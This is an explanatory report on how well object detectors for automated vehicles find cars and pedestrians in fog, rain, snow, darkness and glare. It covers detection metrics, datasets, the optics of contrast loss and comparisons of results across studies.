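# Reliability of Object Detection for Automated Vehicles in Extreme Weather and Poor Lighting

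## What does an object detector do, and how is it scored?

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and marking where each one is. An automated vehicle needs to detect cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and usually does so with a learned model called an object detector. The detector turns sensor data into a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "truck") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the list has no box for a pedestrian, the software that uses it won't brake for that pedestrian. Fog, rain, snow, darkness and glare all cause detectors to miss more objects. Most research papers report a detector's mean average precision (mAP), which does not give the share of objects it misses.

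### From a camera frame to a braking decision

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes a typical research set-up. Its detector is YOLOv8x, a public model from the company Ultralytics. The neural network processes each image once and produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the street. The software drops every box that scores below 0.001, a threshold so low that it removes only the least likely candidates. It then removes duplicates and keeps at most 300 boxes per image. On 21,831 frames from American dashcams, this left 3.34 million boxes, or roughly 150 per frame.

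A detector often draws several boxes around the same car. The usual way to remove these duplicates is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box that remains. If two pedestrians walk close together, their boxes can overlap so much that the procedure deletes the lower-scoring one, even though both are correct.

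The detector next discards any box that scores below a confidence threshold, so the rest of the vehicle's software never receives it. An engineer chooses this threshold rather than the network learning it, and the Ultralytics default is 0.25. Because non-maximum suppression works from the highest score down, cutting the finished list at 0.25 gives the same boxes as running the whole detector at 0.25. Taylor and colleagues use this to calculate the results for every possible threshold from one pass over the data.

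A tracker then links the surviving boxes from frame to frame, so that boxes a fraction of a second apart count as the same cyclist, with a position, speed and direction. Prediction software estimates where the cyclist will go, and the planner chooses steering and braking accordingly. Production vehicles differ from this outline in many details, and their makers publish little about them. Most carry several cameras, and some add radar or lidar.

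A good tracker gives some protection against misses by carrying an object through a short gap in detections. How much it helps depends on whether misses in successive frames are independent. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 40% of frames at random, it would miss her in five consecutive frames only about 1% of the time. But fog persists from frame to frame, so whatever hid her in one frame will probably hide her in the next, and the chance of five misses in a row would then be far higher than 1%.

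A false alarm produces a box that later software can check against other frames or other sensors, and it usually causes a needless slowdown. A miss "leaves no trace at run time", as Taylor and colleagues point out, and it can cause a collision.

### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a one-stage detector that predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. The original version lays a 7 × 7 grid over the image and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Each box's confidence score is the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the expected overlap between the box and that object. A low score can therefore mean that an object is unlikely, or that one is there but the box fits it badly.

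*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. A small network slides over the image features and proposes about 300 regions that might contain an object of any kind. A second network classifies each region and adjusts its box. Faster R-CNN ran at 5 frames a second on the hardware of the time, compared with 45 for YOLO.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) describes DETR, a transformer detector that doesn't need the duplicate-removal step. DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions, more than the number of objects in any normal image. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and the model learns to label the leftover predictions "no object". DETR did better than Faster R-CNN on large objects but worse on small ones. That weakness matters on a road, where an object that looks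 small in the image is often far away.

These distinctions have since become less clear. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, note that most detectors built on convolutional networks, such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still need non-maximum suppression, but YOLOv10 and their own YOLO26 can run without it. All of these designs still produce boxes with scores and use a threshold to decide which boxes to keep.

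### The datasets

Scoring a detector takes images in which people have already marked the objects. Five collections supply much of the evidence on driving:

- *BDD100K*, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018): 100,000 American dashcam videos of 40 seconds, with boxes for ten classes on one frame of each and about as much night as day.
- *ACDC*, by Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021): 4,006 Swiss driving images in fog, rain, snow or darkness, each with a clear-weather daytime image of the same place.
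- *DAWN*, by Kenk and Hassaballah (2020): 1,000 traffic images from web searches, in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms.
- *nuScenes*, by Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019): 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with six cameras, five radars and a lidar.
- KITTI, an older and very widely used set of about 15,000 images, which Kenk and Hassaballah describe as daylight and normal weather only.

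The labels are imperfect, especially in bad weather. When ACDC's annotators could not make out part of a foggy image, they could consult a clear-weather image of the same scene and the surrounding video. DAWN's photographs come from the web, so its annotators had no matching clear-weather images. A car in DAWN that neither the annotator nor the detector could see has no label and never counts as a miss, so measured misses in the thickest weather are probably too low. DAWN also has few labeled people, with only about 6% of its 7,845 boxes (fewer than 500) marking a person. ACDC was originally labeled by pixel rather than with boxes, though later detection studies score it with boxes.

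### Hits, misses and false alarms

To decide whether a box has found a real object, evaluators compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the box and the human-drawn label:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one of them covers}}$$

IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Detections are commonly required to have an IoU of at least 0.5, which is stricter than it sounds. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5. This allows a sideways error of 20 pixels for a pedestrian 60 pixels wide, but only 4 pixels for one 12 pixels wide.

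Scoring matches predicted boxes to real objects in order of confidence, and each object can match only one box. A box that matches an object is a true positive. A box that matches nothing, including a duplicate, is a false positive, or false alarm. A real object without a matching box is a miss. The class usually has to agree too, though Taylor and colleagues group cars, trucks and buses together as vehicles because mistaking a truck for a car is not a safety failure. The survey *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres and ignores overlap. Scores from nuScenes and BDD100K are therefore not comparable.

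Three ratios follow from these counts:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all reported boxes}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all real objects}},\qquad \text{miss fraction}=1-\text{recall}$$

Suppose a frame contains 10 pedestrians and the detector reports 8 boxes, of which 6 are correct. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. Four people are missing from the list. Now lower the threshold (the numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical):

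| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept | Correct | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Miss fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 60 | 9 | 51 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

As the threshold is lowered, recall either rises or stays the same, while precision generally falls, though not at every step. The tenth pedestrian is never detected because the network produced no usable box for her at any score. Taylor and colleagues found the same problem in real data, where between 11 and 18% of labelled objects had no matching box even at the 0.001 floor, so no choice of threshold could detect them.

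Precision is an awkward measure for driving because it depends on the traffic. Two false alarms among fifty real cars barely lower it, while two on an empty road reduce it to zero, yet the vehicle may brake for an object that isn't there in either case. False alarms per image, the mean number of unmatched boxes in a frame, avoids this problem. The miss fraction depends on how it is averaged. If a detector misses the only pedestrian in one frame and finds all nine in another, the miss fraction is 10% when counted over all ten people but 50% when averaged over the two frames. Both conventions are in use, so it is worth checking which one a reported figure follows.

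### Why mAP does not give the miss fraction

Each threshold yields one pair of precision and recall. Sweep the threshold from 1 down to 0 and the pairs trace a curve. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve,

$$AP=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,$$

where $p(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$. Average this over the classes, with a match requiring an IoU of 0.5, and the result is mAP50. Many papers instead report a stricter figure that averages over several IoU requirements and call it mAP or simply AP. The gap between the two is large: Taylor and colleagues measured 53.2 on the strict version and 69.8 at IoU 0.5 for the same YOLOv8x on the same images.

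AP is useful for comparing research models because researchers do not have to agree on a threshold first. However, a vehicle runs at a single threshold, which is one point on the curve, and the area under the curve does not identify that point.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, 2026) trained several detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on 3,563 more, which contained 39,711 cars. The small one-stage model YOLOv8n and Faster R-CNN had similar mAP50 scores on cars, 0.776 and 0.756, but differed in recall and precision. YOLOv8n had a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.82, which means it missed about 11,750 cars and raised about 1.8 false car alarms per image. Faster R-CNN had a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.48, so it missed about 7,700 cars and raised about 9.6 false alarms per image. Most of that difference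 probably comes from where each detector operated on its precision-recall curve, which a different threshold would change.

Averaging over classes also hides poor performance on individual classes. The same YOLOv8n had an mAP50 of 0.60 across cars, buses, trucks and people, but its recall for people was 0.45, so it missed more than half of the labelled pedestrians in clear daylight. This is less alarming than it sounds, because Yu and colleagues report that roughly half of the objects in BDD100K are partly hidden, and a partly hidden pedestrian far down the street is not yet an emergency.

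Another problem, which may be the most important one for bad weather, is that AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. If fog halved every score in a test set and changed nothing else, the order would stay the same, so AP would not change. But a pedestrian detected with a score of 0.40 would now score 0.20, and a vehicle with a threshold of 0.25 would discard that detection. Real fog does not reduce scores so uniformly, but a detector can clearly keep a respectable mAP while the vehicle using it misses objects it would have detected in clear weather.

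### Distribution shift, and who is watching the road

A detector learns from one set of images and is then used on others. Any difference between the two sets is called a distribution shift. For example, driving into snow causes a distribution shift for a detector trained mostly on images of sunny streets.

Yu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 30,000 daytime images from BDD100K, and it scored 30.6 AP on daytime images and 23.6 on images from other times. When they trained the same detector on 30,000 non-daytime images instead, it still scored only 25.3 on non-daytime images. Unfamiliarity therefore explains only 1.7 points of the seven-point gap. The rest seems to come from the images themselves, which are harder for any detector of this kind, however well it is trained. This matters in practice because more training data can make a detector familiar with such images but can't recover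 light that never reached the sensor.

How much a missed object matters depends on whether a person is also watching the road. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises constantly and has to catch whatever the system misses. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, where the system itself monitors the road. A Level 3 system may still hand control back to a person who has been doing something else, provided it gives enough warning, while a Level 4 system has to reach a safe stop without help.

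Levels 3 and 4 apply only inside an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. Level 5 has no such limits, so Sakaridis and colleagues argue that it needs vision that works under any visual condition. The maker of a Level 3 or 4 system can exclude dense fog from the ODD, but this protects people only if something on board recognises dense fog soon enough to act on it. The detector's list of boxes does not reveal the fog by itself, because missed objects shorten the list just as an emptier road would.

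## How do fog, rain, snow, darkness and glare hide objects from a camera?

A camera records how much light reaches each pixel. A detector can find a pedestrian only if her pixels differ from the ones around her and it has learned to recognise that kind of difference. Bad weather and poor light can make the difference look unlike the training data, which more training can help with, but they can also remove it, in which case more training doesn't help.

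### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light. They deflect some of the light from a distant car before it reaches the camera, and they send stray daylight into the car's pixels. Koschmieder's law, the standard model of this, covers both effects. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use it to add fog to simulated driving images, one pixel at a time:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

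$I$ is the brightness the camera records, $J$ is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, and $A$ is the brightness of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that gets through. It decreases as the distance $d$ or the extinction coefficient $\beta$ increases, and $\beta$ is larger in thicker fog.

Now take a pedestrian in a dark coat just in front of a paler wall. Both are at about the same distance, so the fog adds the same $A(1-t)$ to each. Subtracting one from the other leaves

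$$I_{\text{wall}}-I_{\text{coat}} = t\,(J_{\text{wall}}-J_{\text{coat}}),$$

so $t$ is also the share of the contrast that survives. Visibility is the distance at which 5% survives:

$$V=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\beta}\approx\frac{3}{\beta}$$

The 5% is the smallest contrast that people can identify, as Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, explain. A detector's own limit may be higher or lower. For the three fog densities that Panwar and colleagues simulate, the formula gives:

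| β (per metre) | Visibility | Contrast left at 25 m | Contrast left at 50 m | Contrast left at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | about 165 m | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.030 | about 100 m | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.060 | about 50 m | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

Suppose that in clear air the coat has a brightness of 40 and the wall 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, and that the fog has a brightness of 200. At β = 0.03 and a distance of 50 metres, the coat rises to 164 and the wall to 178. The difference between them shrinks from 60 to 13, and at 100 metres it is only 3, which ordinary camera noise can hide. As the outline fades, the detector's confidence score usually falls too, often below the threshold.

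The word "fog" covers a wide range of densities. Officially it means visibility below 1 kilometre, which corresponds to a β of at least 0.003, according to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026). At a β of 0.003, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 86% of her contrast. The equation also assumes evenly spread fog in even daylight, so it fits less well at night, when a car's headlights make the nearby fog glow.

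### Rain and snow

Most raindrops in view are too far away to cover even one pixel. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculated that in heavy rain of 50 mm an hour, only about 1% of drops cover a pixel or more. The rest act together like thin fog. Their model has the same exponential form as the one for fog, $t=e^{-0.312R^{0.67}d}$, with the rainfall rate $R$ in millimetres an hour and $d$ in kilometres. At 50 mm an hour, about 81% of the contrast remains at 50 metres, compared with 22% in the moderate fog in the table.

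Raindrops close to the camera move during the exposure and leave streaks in the image. Each drop gathers light from a wide angle, about 165°, so a streak is often brighter than a dark background. It shows up on a dark coat but is barely visible against the sky. Streaks break up the outlines of objects and add false edges. Snowflakes are larger and slower, so they look more like pale blobs. Snow on the ground also whitens the background, which makes a white car harder to pick out but may make a dark one easier.

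Water on the windscreen seems to impair detection more than water in the air. In *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024) placed single drops on a windscreen, in the camera's line of sight to a pedestrian. Each drop acted as a lens and blurred that part of the image. The confidence score for the pedestrian was above 95% without a drop and fell below the 80% threshold with drops larger than about 3 mm. That threshold is much stricter than the usual 25%. The team also included staff of a thermal-camera maker, whose product did well in the same test.

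Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, tested an exposed camera in real December rain. Their small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, detected a pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry conditions and in 8.3% of frames in rain. With a jet of air blowing water off the lens, it detected the pedestrian in 41.6% of frames. The jet did not clear the rain between the camera and the pedestrian, so drops on the lens probably caused many of the misses. The test was small, with 100 seconds of video for each condition.

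In a larger experiment, reported in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) pasted pictures of drops, dirt, scratches and ice over 480 KITTI images and ran four single-camera detectors on them. On the clean images, the detectors had scored an AP of 86 to 89% for cars. The worst of five raindrop patterns cut this to between 21 and 41%. Most dirt and scratches had little effect, but ice and condensation severely degraded detection when they covered much of the image.

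Camera placement may explain why studies of real rain disagree. Tremblay and colleagues saw no falling rain in the rainy images from nuScenes, only blurred drops on the lens. The detector YOLOv2 scored an mAP of 32.5 on clear images and 16.3 on these. In *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*, Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025) found almost no change on daytime images from BDD100K, where Faster R-CNN's AP at an IoU of 0.5 went from 0.39 to 0.38. BDD100K comes from dashcams, which normally sit behind a windscreen with wipers. Its "rainy" label is also applied loosely, including to some images that look dry.

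Brophy and colleagues also measured how rain changed the pixels. Colour saturation fell by about 20% on objects and 26% in their surroundings. The backgrounds lost detail but the objects did not, which might make some objects easier to separate from the street behind them. Hues shifted towards red, perhaps because wet surfaces reflected brake lights. Reflections on a wet road can also cause false alarms, because a car's reflection shares many of the car's features.

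Rain can also make a detector misclassify an object that it still detects. *GSRAIN* (2026) adds rendered rain to reconstructed street scenes. In one original scene, the small detector YOLO26n identified a truck with a confidence score of 0.63. The score fell to 0.41 as the rain intensified, and at 8.5 mm an hour the detector labelled the truck a car, which is a much less serious error for braking than missing it entirely.

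### Darkness

Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies at random. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the typical variation is $\sqrt{N}$. In daylight, a pixel might collect 3,600 photons from the road and 3,000 from a pedestrian's coat. The difference of 600 is ten times the random variation of 60. With a hundredth of the light, the same pixel collects 36 and 30. The difference of 6 is no larger than the random variation, so a single pixel can't distinguish the coat from the road.

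These low counts are realistic. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) estimates that a camera with small pixels and a 16-millisecond exposure collects only a few dozen photons per pixel across large parts of a night-time street. Better sensor electronics would not remove this noise, because it comes from the light itself.

A longer exposure collects more photons, but anything moving across the view blurs. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives the length of the blur in pixels, for sideways motion, as

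$$\text{blur}=\frac{v\,e\,f}{z\,p},$$

where $v$ is the object's speed, $e$ the exposure time, $f$ the focal length, $z$ the distance and $p$ the width of a pixel. Take a cyclist crossing at 5 metres a second, 20 metres ahead of the colour camera that Jobert and colleagues used (a 5 mm lens and 3.45-micrometre pixels). A 5-millisecond exposure smears the cyclist over about 2 pixels and a 40-millisecond exposure over about 14. The longer exposure collects eight times the light, which improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of only 2.8. *Quanta Perception as Probabilistic Events* (2026) shows the same trade-off on night-time driving with a sensor that records individual photons: combining more frames reduces the noise, and eventually blurs the image.

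On an unlit road, nearly all the useful light comes from the car's headlights. This light spreads out on its way to a pedestrian and again on its way back, so the amount that returns falls with the fourth power of distance, as Jobert and colleagues note. At twice the distance, the camera receives a sixteenth as much light from the pedestrian. The pedestrian also covers a quarter as many pixels, so each of those pixels receives about a quarter as much light. Dipped headlights make this worse because they point downwards and may light only the pedestrian's legs.

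### Glare and tunnel exits

A pixel can hold only a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, more light cannot raise its value, and everything in that part of the image turns the same white. Photographers call this saturation. Liu and colleagues point out that headlamps and street lamps can be 100,000 times brighter than the dark areas near them, which exceeds the range that most sensors can capture in a single exposure.

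Bright lamps also affect pixels that are not saturated. Dust, scratches and the surfaces of the lens spread some of the light across the image, which is called flare. If a lamp is 100,000 times brighter than the road and one part in 100,000 of its light spills onto a patch of road in the image, that patch becomes twice as bright, and the relative contrast of a pedestrian standing there falls by half. Flare can also produce coloured spots that match no object in the street. Ceccarelli and Secci added artificial flare to their KITTI images, and AP fell from 87% to 60% for one detector and from 89% to 57% for another.

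Changing the exposure does not solve the problem of headlight glare at night. Liu and colleagues photographed a cyclist at night with headlights behind him, and simulated a similar scene with a motorcyclist. Lengthening the exposure from 5 to 40 milliseconds made both riders easier to see against the dark, but at 40 milliseconds the headlight flare covered a large part of them.

Daylight at a tunnel exit can cause the same problem as lamps. If the camera sets its exposure for the dark interior, the opening saturates, and a car stopped just outside can disappear into the white area. Some automotive sensors reduce this problem with a large and a small light detector in every pixel. In the design that Liu and colleagues simulated, the small detector is 100 times less sensitive, so it still records detail where the large one has saturated. The combined image kept its contrast both inside the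 tunnel and at the opening. The sensor has to capture this detail because software cannot recover it later.

### Why small, distant and faint objects disappear first

Averaging over $n$ pixels reduces random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. As a rough guide, an object's ease of detection therefore grows with its contrast multiplied by the square root of the number of pixels it covers. Doubling the distance cuts the number of pixels to a quarter, so in clear air this measure halves. In fog with β = 0.03, moving a pedestrian from 25 to 50 metres also cuts the pedestrian's contrast from 47% to 22%, so the measure falls by a factor of more than four. Real detectors don't average pixels this neatly, but they also find objects harder to detect with distance, and more so in fog.

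Distant objects also appear in little detail. The standard YOLOv8 predicts boxes on grids whose smallest cells cover 8 × 8 pixels, so a pedestrian 12 pixels wide spans one and a half cells. Blur of a few pixels can erase the pedestrian's legs, or shift the predicted box enough that it fails the IoU test and the detection counts as a miss.

Drops on the glass are an exception, because a drop can cover a nearby pedestrian as easily as a distant one. Brophy and colleagues found that recall in rain fell by about 6% for large objects and rose by about 2% for medium-sized ones. They suggest that water is more likely to cover part of a large object, though they call their explanations speculative.

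### What image processing can and cannot do

One response is to clean up the image before the detector receives it. For fog, software can solve Koschmieder's equation for the clear image:

$$J=\frac{I-A(1-t)}{t}$$

With $t=0.22$ this multiplies both the faded contrast and the noise by about 4.5, so the pedestrian stands out from the noise no better than before. The result may still help a detector trained only on clear images, because its brightness and contrast are closer to those of the training images. Brightening a dark image has a similar limit, and the review *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026) warns that it can also wash out highlights.

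Removing fog or rain from images before running a detector has had mixed results. Panwar and colleagues found that training a detector directly on foggy images worked better than removing the fog first. Standard measures of how closely a restored image matches the clear original poorly predicted whether restoration helped detection. Their images were simulated and contained only vehicles. For rain, *Leveraging Scene Geometry and Depth Information for Robust Image Deraining* (2024) reports that removing rendered rain raised YOLOv11's recall for vehicles, while Brophy and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which almost every rain-removal method made detection worse. One plausible reason is that the software has to guess what lies behind a drop or streak, and filling the area in smoothly can erase a pedestrian who appears small in the image.

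### Lost information and unfamiliar appearance

If two photographs of the same foggy street, one with a pedestrian and one without, differ by less than the noise, no detector can tell from a single image which is which. It could guess from context, and the vehicle could use earlier frames or another sensor. Saturated pixels and areas behind a thick drop of water similarly lack the information needed to detect an object.

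A detector can fail on an unfamiliar kind of image even when the image contains all the information it needs. Ceccarelli and Secci reweighted the red, green and blue channels of their images, which changed the colours but kept the shapes of the cars. AP fell below 10% for all four single-camera detectors. None had been trained on altered colours, so broader training could probably fix this weakness.

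Rain involves both problems, and Tremblay and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much each contributes. YOLOv2's mAP fell from 34.6 to 20.4 in rendered rain of 200 mm an hour. Retraining on lighter rendered rain raised it to 31.0 at the same rainfall rate, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. On real rainy images from nuScenes, the same retraining raised mAP only from 16.3 to 19.7, closing about a fifth of the gap to clear weather. Removing the rain with software instead raised it to 18.3.

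Lost information may explain only part of the rest of that gap. Real drops covered parts of the lens, but the rendered rain had no drops on the lens, so the detector never had a chance to learn what they look like. The real scenes were also darker. A fairer test would train on plenty of real rain and measure how much of the gap remained. Yu and colleagues' training on non-daytime images, which closed less than two points of a seven-point gap, is closer to that test, but it mainly addresses darkness rather than rain.

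## How much worse is detection in recorded bad weather and at night?

### Five detectors trained in clear daylight

Mahin and colleagues also tested their five detectors, unchanged, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They had trained all five only on clear daytime images, 12,424 of them from BDD100K. Three were YOLO models (the small YOLOv8n and the medium-sized YOLOv8m and YOLO11m), and the others were Faster R-CNN and DETR. The clear-weather test images came from BDD100K and the rest from ACDC: 490 in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night.

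The team scored cars, buses, trucks and people separately. Averaging the four classes gives each detector's mAP50:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 50% |
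| DETR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 63% |

Every detector did worst at night, losing 50% to 63% of its clear-weather score. The detectors lost 19% to 35% in rain and 16% to 24% in snow. In fog, DETR lost 3% and the other four lost practically nothing.

The classes differed widely. These are the mAP50 scores for YOLO11m, the strongest of the five:

| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in the night set |
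|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,000 |
| Person | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 829 |
| Truck | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 22 |
| Bus | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 57 |

YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55% in clear weather to 45% in fog, 42% in rain and 36% at night, when it missed nearly two-thirds of the labelled pedestrians. Ultralytics' evaluation software normally reports recall at the confidence threshold that best balances precision and recall on the test images. If the team used it that way, each condition had its own threshold, chosen from the test results. A vehicle could do worse because its threshold is usually fixed in advance.

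### How far to trust the night result

The night set contains only 22 trucks and 57 buses, yet each class counts for a quarter of the night score. Each of the three YOLO models found 5 of the 22 trucks, a recall of 23% with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 43%. Their recall for trucks in clear weather was 50 to 59%, so they were probably worse at finding trucks at night, but 22 trucks are too few to measure how much worse.

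Leaving out buses and trucks roughly halves the loss. On cars and people alone, YOLO11m loses 27% of its score at night instead of 54%, and the five detectors lose 27 to 39% instead of 50 to 63%. Faster R-CNN, which lost the least over four classes, now has the third-smallest loss. These lower figures are a better guide to night driving in general because they are based on nearly 3,000 objects.

Trucks in ACDC's night images were also hard to recognise when the task was to label every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues trained and tested a network on the night images, and it scored 8.3 out of 100 for trucks. The same design, trained and tested in fog, rain or snow, scored between 62 and 69. The night network probably had too few trucks to learn from. Unfamiliarity with darkness can't explain its low score, since it was trained only on night images.

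Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the ratio of their average score in the four ACDC conditions to their clear-weather score. Faster R-CNN ranks first with 0.80, ahead of YOLO11m with 0.75, even though YOLO11m scored higher in all four conditions. Faster R-CNN has the higher ratio because its clear-weather score is lower, and an engineer who chose by this ratio would pick the detector that performs worse in bad weather.

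DETR comes last by either measure, but this is weak evidence against transformers because this DETR was probably poorly trained. It scored only 0.28 even in clear weather. The team trained all five detectors with the same learning rate and 100 passes over the training data, while DETR's developers used a learning rate ten times lower and at least 300 passes.

Mahin and colleagues' count of 1,661 rainy images is also odd, because Sakaridis and colleagues' 2021 description of ACDC lists only 1,000, of which 500 have public labels. If the extra images include some of ACDC's clear-weather pictures, the true loss in rain is larger than the table shows.

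### Weather, country and camera changed together

BDD100K comes from American dashcams. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded ACDC in Switzerland with a GoPro camera, which they mounted behind the car's windscreen in fog, rain and snow, and in front of it at night and in clear weather. The datasets differ in streets, vehicles, lenses and labelling as well as weather, and any of these differences could make a detector score lower on ACDC than on BDD100K.

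Traffic was also thinner in the ACDC images. Mahin and colleagues' counts work out at about 11 cars per image in the clear BDD100K test set but only 4 or 5 in each of the ACDC sets. Cars in thin traffic hide one another less, which probably makes them easier to detect. This may be why YOLO11m did slightly better on cars in snow than in clear weather, and if so, the table understates how much bad weather harms car detection. For buses, the table may instead overstate the effect, because a detector trained on American buses may have trouble with Swiss ones even in clear weather.

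Testing the same detectors on ACDC's own clear images, taken on the same routes, would remove most of these differences. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, made this comparison with a different detector, built on the large vision transformer EVA-02. After training on ACDC images from all conditions, it reached an AP, on the strict version of the measure, of:

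| Fog | Snow | Rain | Clear | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53.0 | 47.0 | 36.1 | 32.3 | 25.6 |

Clear weather ranked fourth out of five for detection. Shapiro and colleagues explain in their appendix that the clear scenes contain more small, difficult objects, while the foggy scenes contain fewer, larger ones.

Night was the only condition in which the detector scored lower than in clear weather, by 21%. The two sets are fairly comparable, because the camera was outside the windscreen for both. The detector had also trained on real night images. Versions trained only on clear images and synthetic bad weather scored at most 22.1 at night, so training on real night images helped, but it closed only about a third of the gap to clear weather.

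### Why fog seemed harmless

Easier scenes explain part of the fog result, and thin fog may explain more of it. Sakaridis and colleagues selected the parts of their recordings where fog was clearly present, but ACDC doesn't give the visibility in metres. In fog with a visibility of 300 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps about 60% of its contrast, which is plenty for a detector.

Denser fog gives a very different result. In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) added rendered fog to KITTI's clear images, in one example with a visibility of 20 metres. The mAP50 of the detector YOLOv3 fell from 77.5 to 34.2. The fog was artificial, but the street, traffic and labels were the same with and without it, so the fog must have caused the fall.

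Detectors have also had more trouble with real fog in other collections than with ACDC's. DAWN's fog photographs come from the web, where people may be more likely to post dramatic weather. Taylor and colleagues applied a single threshold to all of DAWN, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects, but YOLOv8x missed 25% in fog.

The effect of fog also depends on distance. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) compared YOLOv5's confidence scores for a vehicle at different positions. In daytime fog, the scores came close to those in dry and rainy weather only when the vehicle was near the camera. A test set with mostly large, nearby cars would show little effect of fog, even if the fog hid every car farther away.

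YOLO11m did miss more pedestrians in ACDC's fog than in BDD100K's clear images (55% compared with 45%). Sakaridis and colleagues found something similar with a network that labels images pixel by pixel. It scored 54 for people in fog and between 67 and 78 in the other three conditions, even though it had trained on foggy images. They think distant people probably account for the difference.

### Day and night with the same cameras

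Comparing day and night within one dataset keeps the camera and labelling the same. Mirza and colleagues did this with YOLOv3 on three datasets: A\*3D from Singapore, nuScenes, and one from the robotaxi company Waymo. The table shows their results alongside those from ACDC. The detectors and scoring rules differ, so only the last column allows even a rough comparison.

| Study | Images | Detector | Day or clear | Night | Loss |
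|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirza and colleagues | nuScenes | YOLOv3 | 66.8 | 41.7 | 38% |
| Mirza and colleagues | Waymo | YOLOv3 | 35.5 | 21.9 | 38% |
| Mirza and colleagues | A\*3D | YOLOv3 | 68.9 | 36.5 | 47% |
| Shapiro and colleagues | ACDC | EVA-02 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 21% |
| Mahin and colleagues, cars and people only | BDD100K (clear), ACDC (night) | YOLO11m | 73.5 | 53.5 | 27% |

All five losses are substantial. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and newer detectors may be less affected by darkness, but we can't tell from the table because the images differ too. Training on night images didn't remove the problem. The largest loss in the table is on A\*3D, even though about a quarter of its training images were taken at night.

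Detection worsened more for pedestrians than for cars. On A\*3D, YOLOv3's AP fell by 35% for cars (from 82.3 to 53.4) and by 65% for pedestrians (from 55.5 to 19.5). On nuScenes, it fell by 34% for cars and 42% for pedestrians. One likely reason is that cars, unlike pedestrians, have their own lights.

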